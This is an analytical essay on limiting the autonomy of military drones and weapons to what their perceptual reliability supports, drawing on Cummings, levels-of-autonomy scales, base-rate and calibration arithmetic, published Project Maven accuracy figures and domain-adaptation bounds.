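# Matching Machine Autonomy to Perceptual Reliability in Military Systems

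## The proposal, its origin and what a level of autonomy is

Someone has to decide which parts of a mission military drones, missiles and ground robots may carry out without a person steering them. Under one proposed rule, a system may do on its own only as much as its perception of the situation is reliable enough to support. Mary (Missy) Cummings, an engineer who served as a US Navy officer and pilot from 1988 to 1999, gave the fullest account of the reasoning behind this rule in papers from 2014 and 2017.

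In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Warfare*, a paper for the London policy institute Chatham House, Cummings (2017) compared two orders a commander might give a drone that can fly itself to a target and release a weapon. The first is to hit a static target on a military installation. Cummings thought a drone could do this with a high probability of success, and pointed out that many countries already own missiles that can. The second is to kill a specific person. The drone would have to establish from live imagery that it had found that person, and that its weapon would kill that person and no bystander. Cummings thought no drone could do this in 2017.

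The flying and aiming are much the same in both missions, but they differ in how much depends on the machine's perception at the target. When the target is an installation, people have already decided what stands at the coordinates, and the weapon only has to determine its own position. If those people were wrong, it will accurately hit the wrong building, so perception is still a problem, but one for the planners. When the target is an individual, the machine has to identify that person, determine who else is nearby, and predict whether anyone is about to walk into the blast.

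A system's *level of autonomy* is how much of a given function, such as sensing or deciding, it performs without human approval. Its *perceptual reliability* is how often, under stated conditions, it correctly describes what is in front of it. Under the rule, perceptual reliability sets the maximum level of autonomy but does not by itself justify that level. Cummings separated the technical question of whether a computer can see well enough from the ethical question of whether a robot may take a human life, and better perception will not change the mind of a reader who answers no to the ethical question.

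Her "no" applied to the technology of 2017. She forecast that drones were several years away from being able to judge whether a target meets the criteria for weapon release. The rule would allow a machine more autonomy as its perception improved, so the 2017 verdict could become obsolete while the rule remained sound, and the verdict could also be right even if the rule were not.

### How a machine forms its picture of the world

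Cummings started from a standard description of how people act, the perception–cognition–action loop, in which a person perceives something, thinks about what to do, and acts. A computer in a drone or a car does something similar. Its software assembles sensor readings into a *world model*, an internal reconstruction of its surroundings, and other software consults the model to choose an action. The system has to keep updating the model as things move. In her account, whether an autonomous system works depends on how accurate the model is and how promptly it is updated.

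Perception matters so much to the argument because the machine makes decisions using only its model of the world. If a child behind a parked truck is missing from that model, even good reasoning later in the loop will not correct the omission.

Some world models have to contain far more than others. A drone flying through open sky needs a map of preferred routes, tall obstacles and no-fly zones, a radar to show which altitudes are clear, and satellite positioning. A driverless car needs a map too, but it must also know where every nearby vehicle, pedestrian and cyclist is, and where each will be in a few seconds. It combines cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) and still cannot work through every possibility in the time available, so it acts on a best guess. Cummings's 2017 paper concludes that the best conditions for autonomous systems are those that allow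 a faithful world model in an environment with little uncertainty, which is about as close as it comes to stating the rule in one sentence.

She also distinguished *automated* systems from *autonomous* ones. An automated system follows fixed if–then rules and is deterministic, so the same input always produces the same output unless something breaks. An autonomous system uses probabilities to estimate the best course of action from its sensor data, and the same input may not produce exactly the same behaviour twice. By this test, a drone that takes off, photographs a target and flies home is automated, even if nobody touches the controls.

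The distinction is useful but can mislead in two ways. First, her word "autonomous" describes how a system reasons, whereas a level of autonomy describes how much the system does without human approval. A landmine, for example, detonates without approval but does no real reasoning. Second, a trained image classifier with fixed settings will normally give the same answer to the same image every time, so her definition, read literally, would class it as automated. In the field, though, no two images are the same. For questions about perception, the uncertainty that matters is that a small change in light or angle can change the answer, and the designers cannot list in advance which changes will do so.

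### Skills, rules, knowledge and expertise

To describe which tasks suit a machine, Cummings (2014), in *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?*, adapted a scheme that the engineer Jens Rasmussen had published in 1983, which sorts behaviour into skills, rules and knowledge. She added expertise as the top level and named the scheme SRKE after the four initials. She plotted the levels against uncertainty, meaning that nobody can determine the situation precisely, often because information is missing or degraded and many variables are unknown. She illustrated the scheme with examples from the cockpit.

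*Skills* are movements that become automatic with practice. Student pilots spend most of their training learning to scan the instruments, notice when the aircraft is not doing what it should, and correct it. Control engineers build machines to work the same way, by measuring the gap between the actual and intended states and closing it. Machines do this better than people. Cummings noted that people struggle to stay focused for more than 20 to 30 minutes and that their nerves and muscles add a lag of about half a second, while aircraft have for years landed themselves more smoothly than pilots do.

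*Rules* apply when a warning light goes on. The pilot first steadies the aircraft, which is a skill, and then looks up the procedure in the manual, because there are too many to memorise. A computer will follow a procedure more consistently than any human. Choosing the procedure is harder, since one alarm can indicate several different faults and faults sometimes occur together. The Global Hawk, a large US surveillance drone, works at this level, since it can land itself if it loses its communications link. Cummings wrote that, as of 2017, nobody had demonstrated that it could reason through every situation it might encounter.

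A person relies on *knowledge* when no procedure fits. The pilot quickly mentally simulates the outcome of each option, as the captain of US Airways Flight 1549 did in 2009 before ditching in the Hudson River.

*Expertise* builds on knowledge, but people gain it only by experiencing uncertainty. Cummings considers a pilot with thousands of trouble-free hours less of an expert than one who has spent the same hours dealing with failures. Experts judge quickly, without comparing every alternative. Her 2017 paper gives weapon release as an example of a time-critical setting where people need this ability.

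She used the ladder to divide work between people and machines. Skill-based work is the best candidate for automation, and rule-based work is a possible one if the rules are well established and tested. For knowledge-based work, software can organise and filter data for a person. Human reasoning is superior at the level of expertise, where the machine acts as a teammate. She added that there are no clear thresholds between the four levels.

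Whether a task suits automation depends on sensing as well as on how hard the task is to think through. Cummings wrote that for even a skill, the lowest level, to be a good candidate, "uncertainty should be low and sensor reliability high". An autopilot meets this condition because its gyroscopes, accelerometers and satellite navigation measure the state of the aircraft more precisely than a pilot's senses can. Driverless mining trucks meet it too. They shuttle between fixed points day and night, so predictably that engineers have to program in some variation to stop them wearing ruts in the road. Surgery is also a motor skill, but in 2014 even the most advanced surgical robots were still remote-controlled instruments, because they lacked sensors mature enough for closed-loop control. Driving met the condition only in part. Cars could park themselves, but following a traffic officer's gestures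 was extremely difficult for them.

Good sensors can also fail. In the Air France 447 crash of 2009, ice affected the system that measures airspeed, and it gave the pilots false information. Cummings used the case to show that uncertainty can arise inside the machine. The case fits her argument less well than it seems to, because the pilots then had to cope, and by her own account they lacked the knowledge and expertise to do so.

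The sensor condition matters more to this argument than the ladder, which sorts tasks by the kind of thinking they demand of a human. People recognise a familiar face with almost no effort, which looks like a clear case of skill, yet the 2017 paper treats identifying a specific target as knowledge-based reasoning because the task is hard for computers. Where the ladder and the sensor condition give different answers, as with faces and traffic officers, the quality of the machine's perception is the better guide to what it can do alone, and the task's rung on the ladder is of rather little use to a designer.

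Cummings (2018) restated the framework in *Informing Autonomous System Design* for people who allocate functions between humans and autonomous systems. The same year, she used it in a proposal for certifying such systems.

### From the Fitts list to levels and stages

The idea of dividing work between people and machines according to which does it better is much older. In 1951 ten psychologists, with Paul Fitts of Ohio State University as their editor, wrote *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, Henneman and colleagues, 1951) for the US board planning the future of air navigation and traffic control. They considered four possible arrangements, from fully automatic control to human controllers with better displays and computers. To choose among them, they asked what people and machines were each good at and summed up the answer in eleven short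 statements.

According to six of the statements, people were better than the machines of the day at detecting faint light or sound, perceiving patterns, improvising, storing large amounts of information for years and recalling the relevant part, reasoning from particular cases to general principles, and exercising judgement. Machines were better at responding quickly and forcefully, doing repetitive work, storing information briefly and then erasing it, deducing, calculating, and doing many things at once.

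The group illustrated perception with the example of a person recognizing their own car among others in different light, from different angles and under varying amounts of dust. Engineers had not built an instrument that versatile. A targeting system has to do nearly the same thing to recognize a particular truck.

The psychologists limited their list to "present-day machines" and warned that nobody could foresee what engineers would build later. Many readers forgot these caveats. In *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, De Winter and Dodou (2011) cite Thomas Sheridan, one of the field's leading engineers, as saying that the list was never meant as gospel, although many of his colleagues took it that way. They also trace its nickname, MABA-MABA ("men are better at, machines are better at"), to 1970. Many versions of the list appeared, and the table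 that Cummings attributed to Fitts in 2014 is not the 1951 text. It compares humans and machines on eight attributes, and on perception it rates machines as coping poorly with variation.

A comparison of this kind goes out of date. In *What Can the History of Function Allocation Tell Us*, a review that had not yet been peer reviewed, Dickerson, Watkins and colleagues (2025) at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission observe that machines now rival or exceed people at some tasks that once seemed uniquely human. They suggest that a fixed choice between human and machine may no longer have a role, and that designers may need to place tasks on a continuum that shifts with context. Cummings's diagram, which shows computers as strong at the bottom and humans as strong at the top, could go out of date in the same way.

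The 1951 list gives a yes or a no for each task. Engineers wanted something finer, and the answer was a scale of ten levels, which goes back to Sheridan and his colleague William Verplank. It describes how a person and a computer can share a decision. In the version that Cummings reproduced, the levels run roughly like this:

| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help; the human decides and acts |
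| 2 | Sets out all the options |
| 3 | Cuts the options to a few |
| 4 | Recommends one |
| 5 | Carries out its recommendation if the human approves |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, and always reports afterwards |
| 8 | Acts, and reports if the human asks |
| 9 | Acts, and reports only if it decides to |
| 10 | Decides and acts alone, and ignores the human |

For weapons, the step from level 5 to level 6 matters most. At level 5 the weapon fires only if a person approves, whereas at level 6 it fires unless a person vetoes it, so an operator who is distracted, overloaded or cut off by jamming has in effect consented. An *autonomous weapon* usually means one that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. By that definition, a weapon can be autonomous from level 6 upwards, even though an operator at level 6 can still veto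 an attack.

A single autonomy level for a whole system can hide differences between the stages of its work. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) therefore assigned a separate level to each of four stages of information processing: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action, and carrying it out. They offered the model as an objective basis for deciding which functions to automate, and how far.

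An armed surveillance drone, for example, can have a different level of autonomy for each function. It flies its route, holds its altitude and avoids obstacles by itself, then reports to the operator, so navigation is at level 7. If the radio link fails, it lands without consulting anyone, and navigation is close to level 10 for those minutes. Its detection software searches the video and selects four vehicles out of several hundred for the operator to consider. The operator picks one, so detection is at level 3. Weapon release stays at level 1, where the operator chooses to fire and pulls the trigger, or at level 5, where the software proposes a shot and waits for approval. A commander would learn nothing useful from hearing this aircraft called "semi-autonomous". The rule about perception has to be applied to each function separately, and the results will differ, because the drone needs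 to perceive very little to hold its altitude and a great deal to distinguish one truck from another.

The stages also affect one another, which the level numbers do not reflect. The operator who approves a shot at level 5 sees the four vehicles that the software marked. The operator's decision therefore depends on the software's perception, which may have missed the right vehicle or mistaken an ambulance for a troop carrier. A low level at the moment of release does not prove that a person has looked at the scene, so perceptual reliability matters even for systems that never fire on their own.

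### The critics, and a complaint about numbers

Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, criticized all methods that use lists or levels to divide work between people and machines. They argued that these methods wrongly treat people and machines as interchangeable, as if a computer could take over one function and leave the rest of the system unchanged. In their view, automation transforms what people do and forces them to adapt their skills and routines. An operator who used to search raw video and now receives a shortlist has a different job and can make different mistakes. For Dekker and Woods, the pressing question was how to make people and automation work well together.

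*The ironies of human factors* (2025) traces the complaint back to Fitts. It argues that human engineering needed from the beginning to make people perform as reliably as the machines they were measured against.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens replied that their critics had caricatured the 2000 framework and made factual and conceptual errors about it. They have a point, since they had already written in the abstract of the 2000 paper that automation changes human activity and does not merely supplant it. Fitts's group had seen some of this too, and warned that a pilot who relies on the autopilot may lose skill at flying by hand. But a framework can acknowledge that automation changes human activity without predicting what operators will do. Jamieson and Skraaning, responding to a colleague in the same field, shared his doubt that models of types and levels describe how operators behave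 in complex systems, and described a frustrating gap between the models' predictions and real-life observations.

De Winter and Dodou defend the Fitts list as a scientific theory that explains allocations people have already made. They hold that it captures the most important regularity of automation: people automate where the machine outperforms the human, and there is no sense in doing so where it does not. They also say that the list, in that role, does not aim to guide engineering decisions. Cummings wants guidance for engineers, so even if de Winter and Dodou are right about the list, their argument does not extend to her use of the same idea.

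Given this criticism, a designer deciding whether a human should take over where a machine sees poorly has to compare the machine with the human who will actually be there. That person may have watched a screen for six hours while the software did the looking. Comparing the machine with a fresh, fully attentive pilot would overstate how well the human would perform.

Cummings had read Dekker and Woods, and in 2014 she partly accommodated their objections. She presented SRKE as a way of thinking about design, with a set of questions for engineers. Can the sensors supply the necessary data reliably enough to approximate a trained human's skill? Is there so much uncertainty in the environment or the sensors that a human must supervise? These two questions nearly restate the rule. The other questions included whether people could make up for weak sensors without becoming overloaded, and whether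 a human could coach the automation. In her own work on a search task in which one operator controlled several robots, letting the human guide a highly automated system produced results up to 50 per cent better than letting the automation run alone. The result comes from one task and the figure is an upper bound, but it shows an arrangement that a simple choice between human and machine leaves out.

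Her own objection was to how engineers read the levels. In the National Academies' *Man vs. Machine or Man + Machine?* (2018), the record of a workshop session on drones in US airspace, she complained that her students are very literal and will design to level five if told that it exists. But a single mission, she said, has several levels at once, which vary by task and even by phase of flight. The students' habit reflects an attitude she had described in 2014, when she wrote that the predominant engineering view was to automate as much as possible and that many control engineers regarded the human as a disturbance to design out. People with that attitude can easily read a scale from 1 to 10 as a measure of progress. The rule about perception gives them a reason to stop partway up the scale, at a different level for each function.

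### The argument as four premises

Cummings's case for limiting what machines do alone depends on four claims, which she did not set out as a list:

1. Engineers can measure a system's perceptual reliability for given conditions.
2. That reliability falls in *novel situations*, meaning those that the system's training examples did not cover.
3. Humans judge better than the machine in those situations.
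4. A human can come into the decision while it still matters.

Without premise 1, nobody can say where the ceiling lies, so the rule cannot be applied. The remedy depends on premises 3 and 4, which can fail even if the diagnosis is right. When a machine sees badly in dust and smoke, a person looking at the same video may see no better, in which case the sensible course is to hold fire or not to send the weapon. Or the person may see better but have only four seconds to understand the scene. Fitts and colleagues doubted premise 4 in 1951. They thought that people on the whole make poor monitors, urged great caution in assuming that someone can "take over" when a complex machine breaks down, and preferred to have machines watch over humans in matters of safety.

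Cummings based premise 2 on the argument that a program which learns from data depends on the quality of that data, and is not guaranteed to detect a pattern that is new to it or even slightly different from those it has learned. The accuracy figures in her 2017 paper are long out of date. She cited a 2012 algorithm that identified objects with 15.8 per cent accuracy among some 22,000 categories, and work from 2014 that reached 60 to 70 per cent among 1,000. (Her 2014 article had described the 15.8 per cent as accuracy in recognising cats in unlabelled images, so the two papers are inconsistent about what it measured.) Image recognition has improved greatly since then, but this does not refute premise 2, which concerns what happens to the same program when the pictures change. The old scores never supported the premise either, because they measure only how often a program was right on one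 collection of pictures. The example she showed at the workshop is more relevant. A vision system took a stop sign for a speed-limit sign after someone had stuck a few pieces of tape on it.

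## Perceptual reliability and why one accuracy figure does not measure it

Cummings's first premise is that engineers can measure how reliably a system perceives under given conditions. They show the system scenes whose contents are already known and count its mistakes. A single percentage does not show what kinds of mistakes the system made, and it may not hold when the system is used somewhere else.

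### Misses, false alarms and how common the targets are

Software that looks for tanks in drone video can fail to report a tank, which is a *missed detection*, or mistake a tractor for a tank, which is a *false detection*. The software typically gives each object a score and reports those above some threshold, so engineers can adjust the threshold to reduce one kind of error by accepting more of the other. A force that expects an attack may prefer a low threshold and accept many false detections. A weapon that fires on its own detections needs a high threshold, because a false detection could kill the tractor's driver.

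A person who receives an alarm needs to know the detector's *precision*, the share of its alarms that are right. Precision depends heavily on the *base rate*, the share of real targets among everything the detector looks at. Suppose a detector catches 95 per cent of targets and wrongly flags 5 per cent of other vehicles. If 10,000 vehicles pass and 100 of them are targets, it flags 95 of the targets and 495 of the 9,900 other vehicles. Only 95 of its 590 alarms, or about 16 per cent, are right.

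Now move the detector to an assembly area behind the front, where half of the 10,000 vehicles are targets. It catches 4,750 of them and wrongly flags 250 of the rest, so 95 per cent of its alarms are right. It is the same machine with the same settings. If *d* is the share of targets it detects, *f* the share of other objects it wrongly flags and *b* the base rate, then

precision = *d* × *b* / (*d* × *b* + *f* × (1 − *b*))

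Overall accuracy, the share of all vehicles that the detector classifies correctly, is 95 per cent in both places, so it does not reveal the difference between them. On the road, a detector that never raised an alarm would be 99 per cent accurate.

Even if the detector found all 100 targets on the road, its precision would rise only to 17 per cent. For 95 per cent of its alarms to be right on that road, it could wrongly flag only about 1 in 2,000 other vehicles, instead of 1 in 20. The 1 in 20 figure is itself an average over the vehicles the testers happened to include. Bulldozers look like tanks more often than delivery vans do, so a detector that did well among vans may do much worse near a building site.

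Some people in the US military seem to reason this way about a war with China. *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), an interview, discusses an argument that sources made to Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter. Once commercial ships had had time to leave a section of sea, commanders might treat it as enemy waters and accept algorithms that can detect that something is there but not which ship it is, though they would not accept them in a city. The arithmetic is sound, since almost everything left in the area would be a target and even a crude detector would have high precision. But the argument depends entirely on the civilians having left. A fishing boat with a dead radio or an American vessel would lower the base rate of targets without any change in the software. Manson singled out the American vessel as the case needing care.

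A second source of evidence can also raise precision. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses imagery for the US government, said in The Cipher Brief's *Leveraging AI in No-Fail Mission for U.S. Intelligence* that he always looks for an identification resting on more than one source. Suppose a second sensor with the same error rates examines the 590 alarms from the road, and its mistakes are independent of the first sensor's. It will confirm about 90 of the 95 real targets and about 25 of the 495 false ones, which raises precision from 16 to 78 per cent. However, requiring both sensors to agree means missing about 10 targets in 100 instead of 5. These figures also depend heavily on the assumption that the mistakes are independent, and two cameras looking at the same inflatable decoy will probably both identify it as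 a tank.

### Detecting, classifying, identifying and inferring intent

"Seeing a target" covers at least four tasks. The system may have to detect that an object is present, classify it as a tank or a truck, identify it as one particular vehicle or person, or infer what the people there intend to do. A system that is reliable at one of these tasks may be unreliable at another.

Even classification needs to be more specific for some tasks than for others. Pierson (2026), a former head of analysis at NGA, writes in *Sensing the Threat* that an analyst can often manage with "tank" or "truck", whereas targeting may require telling a T-72 from a T-90, and a wrong answer there has legal consequences and risks escalation. Identifying the tank model correctly may still not be enough, since Russia and Ukraine both use T-72s.

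Intent is even harder to identify because much of the evidence is not in the picture. Whitworth described his agency's targeting work as separating combatants from non-combatants, but two men with the same build and clothes can differ in which they are. Buildings raise a similar difficulty, since a detector can outline one perfectly without helping to establish what it is. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* describes a strike on a school, where the military had missed a note that recorded what the building was.

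The errors also accumulate. If a system is right 90 per cent of the time at each of the four tasks, given that it got the previous one right, it gets all four right only 66 per cent of the time.

The order of difficulty holds only when the viewing conditions are the same. Whitworth compared his agency's work with an automated passport gate, which identifies individuals, nominally a much harder task than detection. The gate does it easily because the traveller's face fills about 80 per cent of the camera's view and the traveller wants to be recognised. The objects his agency looks for in satellite images fill about 0.02 per cent of the view, and somebody is usually trying to hide them.

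The premise that reliability can be measured is safer for some tasks than for others. Engineers can check a classification against a tank they parked in the field themselves. But they can score a system on intent only if they know what the people in the footage meant to do, and that information is often unavailable.

### Confidence scores and the Air Force test

Detection software usually states how sure it is. The models in Maven Smart System, the US military's main targeting platform, assign a confidence score to each potential detection, according to Vision of Humanity. A score is useful if it has good *calibration*, which means that the stated confidence agrees with how often the system is right. Testers check this by grouping detections by their score and counting the correct ones in each group. With invented numbers, the results for two detectors might look like this:

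| Stated confidence | Right out of 100, well-calibrated detector | Right out of 100, overconfident detector |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | 35 |
| 70% | 70 | 45 |
| 90% | 90 | 55 |

Operators who have seen the right-hand column can correct for this, but others will treat an output that has about a 50% chance of being correct as nearly certain.

A detector can be well calibrated and still be useless. Software that attached a confidence of 1 per cent to every vehicle on the road described above would be perfectly calibrated, but it would not help anyone tell targets from other vehicles. Calibration can also fail when the proportion of targets changes. If engineers had tuned the earlier detector on pictures in which half the vehicles were targets, it would correctly attach 95 per cent confidence to its alarms on those pictures. On the road it would still attach 95 per cent confidence to its alarms,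 but only 16 per cent of them would be right, even though the images were no harder.

The best-known military example of bad calibration is an experimental target recognition program that Major General Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force described in 2021. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, published in Defense One, reported his account. The program first received data from a sensor looking for a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle, and then from a different sensor looking for several missiles from almost directly above. Simpson said it was accurate "maybe about 25 percent of the time" but estimated its success rate at 90 per cent. He blamed the training data, not the algorithm.

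The 90 per cent was thus the program's own confidence, not a score from an earlier test or what the Air Force had assumed. The 25 per cent is an officer's rough figure from a talk, and the report does not give the number of images or define "accurate". When Air Force Times retold the story, it placed the result "in real conditions", though Simpson had described a test with a change of sensor. Still, the gap between 25 and 90 is too wide for loose wording to explain. A rule that blocked decisions at low confidence would not have caught these errors, because the program's confidence was high.

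Pierson writes that US doctrine for handling confidence and uncertainty in machine outputs is limited, and that organisations therefore fall back on manual review. Given the Air Force result, that seems sensible until somebody has checked the confidence scores against outcomes.

### The published figures for Project Maven

Most public figures on military computer vision come from Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to find objects in drone video. These figures are hard to compare because almost every one measures something different.

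*How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Manson's book on Project Maven, reports that more than half of the system's detections were incorrect in its first deployment, in Somalia, which means its precision was below 50%. Manson told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that part of the difficulty was that the software assessed each frame of video separately, so its markings flickered on and off. It also picked up everything in view, and the analysts soon stopped using it.

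In 2024, Bloomberg published the most quoted comparison with people. As The Kyiv Independent relayed it, soldiers correctly identified a tank 84 per cent of the time and Maven about 60 per cent, with Maven's figure falling to 30 per cent in snow, to which the early software had not been adapted. These rates do not measure how often the software mistook something else for a tank, so they cannot show how likely an alarm was to be correct. Their precision also depends on the number of images tested. If the testers used 50, a score of 60 per cent is compatible with a true rate of about 46 to 74 per cent. If they used 1,000, the range narrows to between 57 and 63 per cent.

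A single success is even weaker evidence. OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) describes a 2020 exercise in North Carolina in which software picked out a decommissioned tank in satellite pictures and soldiers confirmed the choice before a rocket launcher received the message. This was an achievement for the people who had connected the system, but as a measurement of perception it has a sample size of one.

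*Point, click, destroy* (2026), another review of Manson's book, reports that models which succeeded 70 per cent of the time in Afghanistan succeeded 30 per cent of the time in the Philippines, where people stood out less against the jungle than they had against dusty ground. A buyer who relied on the Afghan figure would have badly overestimated the software's performance in the Philippines. The review also reports that Maven was still producing ten incorrect detections per square kilometre long after US forces began using it to support Ukraine. This rate does not give precision without the number of correct detections, but it does indicate the workload. A search of 1,000 square kilometres would produce 10,000 false detections, which would take one person nearly 28 hours to dismiss at ten seconds each.

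These scores are old and do not show whether the software now in use is reliable. The teams supporting Ukraine had algorithms retrained overnight, and the same review reports that they cut the number of algorithms from more than 1,500 to about two dozen.

No accuracy figure for Maven or a comparable system in 2025 or 2026 appears to be public, although US forces used Maven in their 2026 campaign against Iran. NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* describes the agency's models as telling objects from non-objects "with high accuracy". When The Cipher Brief asked Whitworth about progress, he said the best way to judge a year was by how quickly the agency ran its models on new images, and that this delay had improved by 80 per cent. Pierson calls the technology mature and blames institutions for its slow adoption. She may be right, since she had access to results that outsiders lack, but her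 paper supports the claim with examples of use, not error rates. Manson told Bateman that automatic target recognition aboard US drones had not been successful so far, which suggests that even if the technology is mature for analysing satellite images, it is not yet mature on computers small enough for a drone to carry.

Some of this secrecy is reasonable, because an enemy who saw published results showing that a detector fails in fog would know when to move. NGA does, however, have a procedure for checking models. ISS Tracker's *NGA pushes AI adoption as demand grows for always-on intelligence* (2026) describes a 90-day process in which companies submit computer vision models for the agency to validate. So the measurements that the first premise requires may well exist, but people outside the government cannot check how good they are or how often anyone repeats them.

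### Where machines see better than people

None of these numbers shows that a person would do better overall. Manson gives the example of five people who, before Maven, stared at drone video all day and still missed much of what was on it.

*Point, click, destroy* describes a drone strike that American forces were about to launch when an analyst noticed a shepherd walking into view. The analyst had taken 40 seconds to spot him. When the Maven team later ran the software on the same video, it detected the man in less than a second. During a live raid in Somalia, an algorithm marked someone hiding in the bushes whom no human screener had seen. In 1951, Fitts's group listed picking out faint signals as something people do better than machines, and these cases count against that part of the list. But they are only two cases, and they concern only missed detections. Software that marks everything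 in view would also mark the shepherd within a second. To know whether the software detected people better than the analysts did, one would also need its false detections on the same footage.

The gains in volume are better documented. Defense Daily's *Maven Speeding Ability To Comb Through Imagery, NGA's Whitworth Says* reports that NGA's analysts got through 40 per cent more imagery in a year with help from computer vision. Whitworth told a conference that one targeting cell cut the time from sensing a target to engaging it from hours to minutes in an exercise (Breaking Defense, 2025). Kraus reports that on its busiest day the US Army corps supporting Ukraine passed on 267 possible targets with Maven's help.

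Machines also have an advantage in tasks that require less interpretation. Pierson considers computer vision proven at two such tasks. *Change detection* compares a new image of a place with earlier ones and marks the differences. *Persistent object monitoring* follows vehicles or ships across many images over time. Software can detect a change without knowing what the new object is, and it can do both tasks over areas that no team of people could keep watching. It can also use sensors that work outside human vision. *Maven, a system that analyzes satellite data to identify targets* explains that radar and infrared let Maven's satellites observe through cloud. Some of that benefit comes from the sensor, since an analyst can look at a radar image too.

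We have to look to planning, rather than perception, for a recent trial that counted the output of people and software on the same task. In an Air Force exercise called DASH-2, each side received a set of targets, aircraft and weapons and had to produce detailed plans of attack. Human staff using traditional methods produced three plans in about 16 minutes, and the AI tools produced ten in roughly eight seconds, according to ThreatBeat's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can*, which summarises a report in Breaking Defense. The AI tools were therefore about 400 times as fast per plan, but not all of their plans would have worked. As with 590 alarms of unknown precision, somebody still has to find the good ones, and the comparison should include the time this takes. If checking a plan takes five minutes, checking all ten takes 50, which removes most of the speed advantage.

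### How to state reliability

A usable statement of perceptual reliability names the task and the conditions, gives both error rates with their uncertainty, and then applies a base rate. Suppose an imaginary detector, using a near-vertical camera in clear daylight over dry ground, found 285 of 300 tanks (95 per cent, with an interval of 92 to 97) and wrongly flagged 100 of 2,000 other vehicles (5 per cent, with an interval of 4 to 6). Where 1 vehicle in 100 is a tank, between 13 and 19 per cent of the detector's alarms will be correct.

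The intervals are the ranges of true rates that fit the test results reasonably well, and they shrink as the test grows. They account only for chance in the choice of test cases, so a change of season or camera angle can put the true rate far outside them. They are also valid only if the cases are independent. Three hundred video frames of the same ten tanks are closer to ten cases than to three hundred, even if software scores every frame separately.

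When targets are rare, testing a detector takes many harmless examples. The detector on the road needed to wrongly flag no more than about 1 vehicle in 2,000. If testers show a system *n* harmless vehicles and it flags none of them, they can be 95 per cent confident only that its true false-alarm rate is below about 3/*n*. They would therefore need some 6,000 harmless vehicles, varied enough to represent the road, and the system would have to flag none of them. A perfect score on 100 vehicles is consistent with a false-alarm rate as high as 3 per cent, at which three-quarters of the alarms on that road would be false.

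Engineers can supply the error rates after a test, but the base rate has to come from someone who knows what is on the road that day, and it can change within hours. If refugees begin to use the road in the afternoon, a larger share of the alarms will be false, even though the error rates from the test are still correct.

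## Why learned perception fails in situations unlike its training cases

If it snows on that road, the error rates from the test may no longer be correct either. Cummings's second premise is that a system becomes less reliable in novel situations. This happens in large part because of how such systems learn.

### How a classifier learns from examples

Suppose engineers want software that tells tanks from other vehicles. They collect 20,000 photographs, and people label each one "tank" or "other". The software is a long formula with millions of adjustable numbers that turns a photograph's pixels into a score for each label. The numbers start out random, so the first scores are no better than guesses. A training program runs a few photographs through the formula, compares the scores with the labels, calculates which small change to each number would reduce the error, and makes those changes.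 It repeats this many thousands of times.

The engineers set aside 4,000 of the photographs for the test. If the software gets 5 per cent of them wrong, its true error rate is probably between 4.3 and 5.7 per cent, but only for photographs sampled in the same way as those 4,000.

A model also learns any regularity that separates the labels, including accidental ones. If most of the tanks in the collection stood on mud and most of the other vehicles stood on tarmac, the model treats mud as evidence of a tank. It may then mistake a tank on a motorway for a lorry. The test will not expose this, because the tanks in its 4,000 photographs also stand mostly on mud. Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021), in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, write that vision models systematically exploit shortcuts shared by the training and test pictures.

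### A bound on the error in a new setting

A commander could tolerate some extra error in a new place if somebody could say how much to expect. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved an upper limit. It applies to software that answers a yes-or-no question, such as whether a vehicle is a tank:

error in the new setting ≤ error in the old setting + ½*d* + λ

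The error in the old setting is the ordinary test error. To define the distance between the two settings, *d*, Ben-David and colleagues consider every pair of classifiers that the learning method could have produced and compare how often each pair disagrees in the two settings. Half of *d* is the largest change in this disagreement rate for any pair. The last term, λ (lambda), is the sum of the errors in the old and new settings for the single classifier that does best on both together.

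Suppose a classifier is wrong about 5 per cent of pictures in clear weather, and an army moves it to a snowy region. Among all the pairs of classifiers, the pair whose rate of disagreement changes most disagrees about 3 per cent of clear pictures and 40 per cent of snowy ones, so ½*d* is 37 percentage points. The best single classifier for both kinds of weather would get 2 per cent wrong in clear weather and 6 per cent wrong in snow, so λ, the sum of the two, is 8 points. The original classifier's error in snow is then at most 5 + 37 + 8 = 50 per cent.

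The proof compares the trained classifier, *h*, with the best joint classifier, *j*. Whenever *h* is wrong about a snowy picture, either *j* is also wrong or the two disagree, so the error of *h* in snow is at most the error of *j* in snow plus their disagreement in snow. By the definition of *d*, that disagreement is at most their disagreement in clear weather plus ½*d*. If they disagree about a clear picture, one of them must be wrong, so their disagreement in clear weather is at most the sum of their errors there. Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

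Before the army reaches the snowy region, its engineers know only the first term. To estimate *d*, they need pictures from the new setting, but the pictures don't need labels. The paper's method for estimating a closely related distance is to mix pictures from both settings and train a second classifier to sort them by origin. The better it sorts them, the farther apart the settings are. One reconnaissance flight might supply enough pictures for this, but λ also depends on the error in the new setting, which nobody can calculate without correct labels from there. Ben-David and colleagues assume that λ is small. This is often reasonable, since one good classifier could probably recognize tanks both with and without snow.

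The assumption can fail badly in war. Suppose armed groups drive white pickup trucks in one country and aid workers drive them in another. The pictures from the two countries could be identical, making *d* zero, yet any classifier that was right about the trucks in one country would be wrong about them in the other. A careful engineer who compared the two sets of pictures would find no difference and might approve the system. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) makes the general point that a classifier may adapt poorly even when the distance between the settings is zero.

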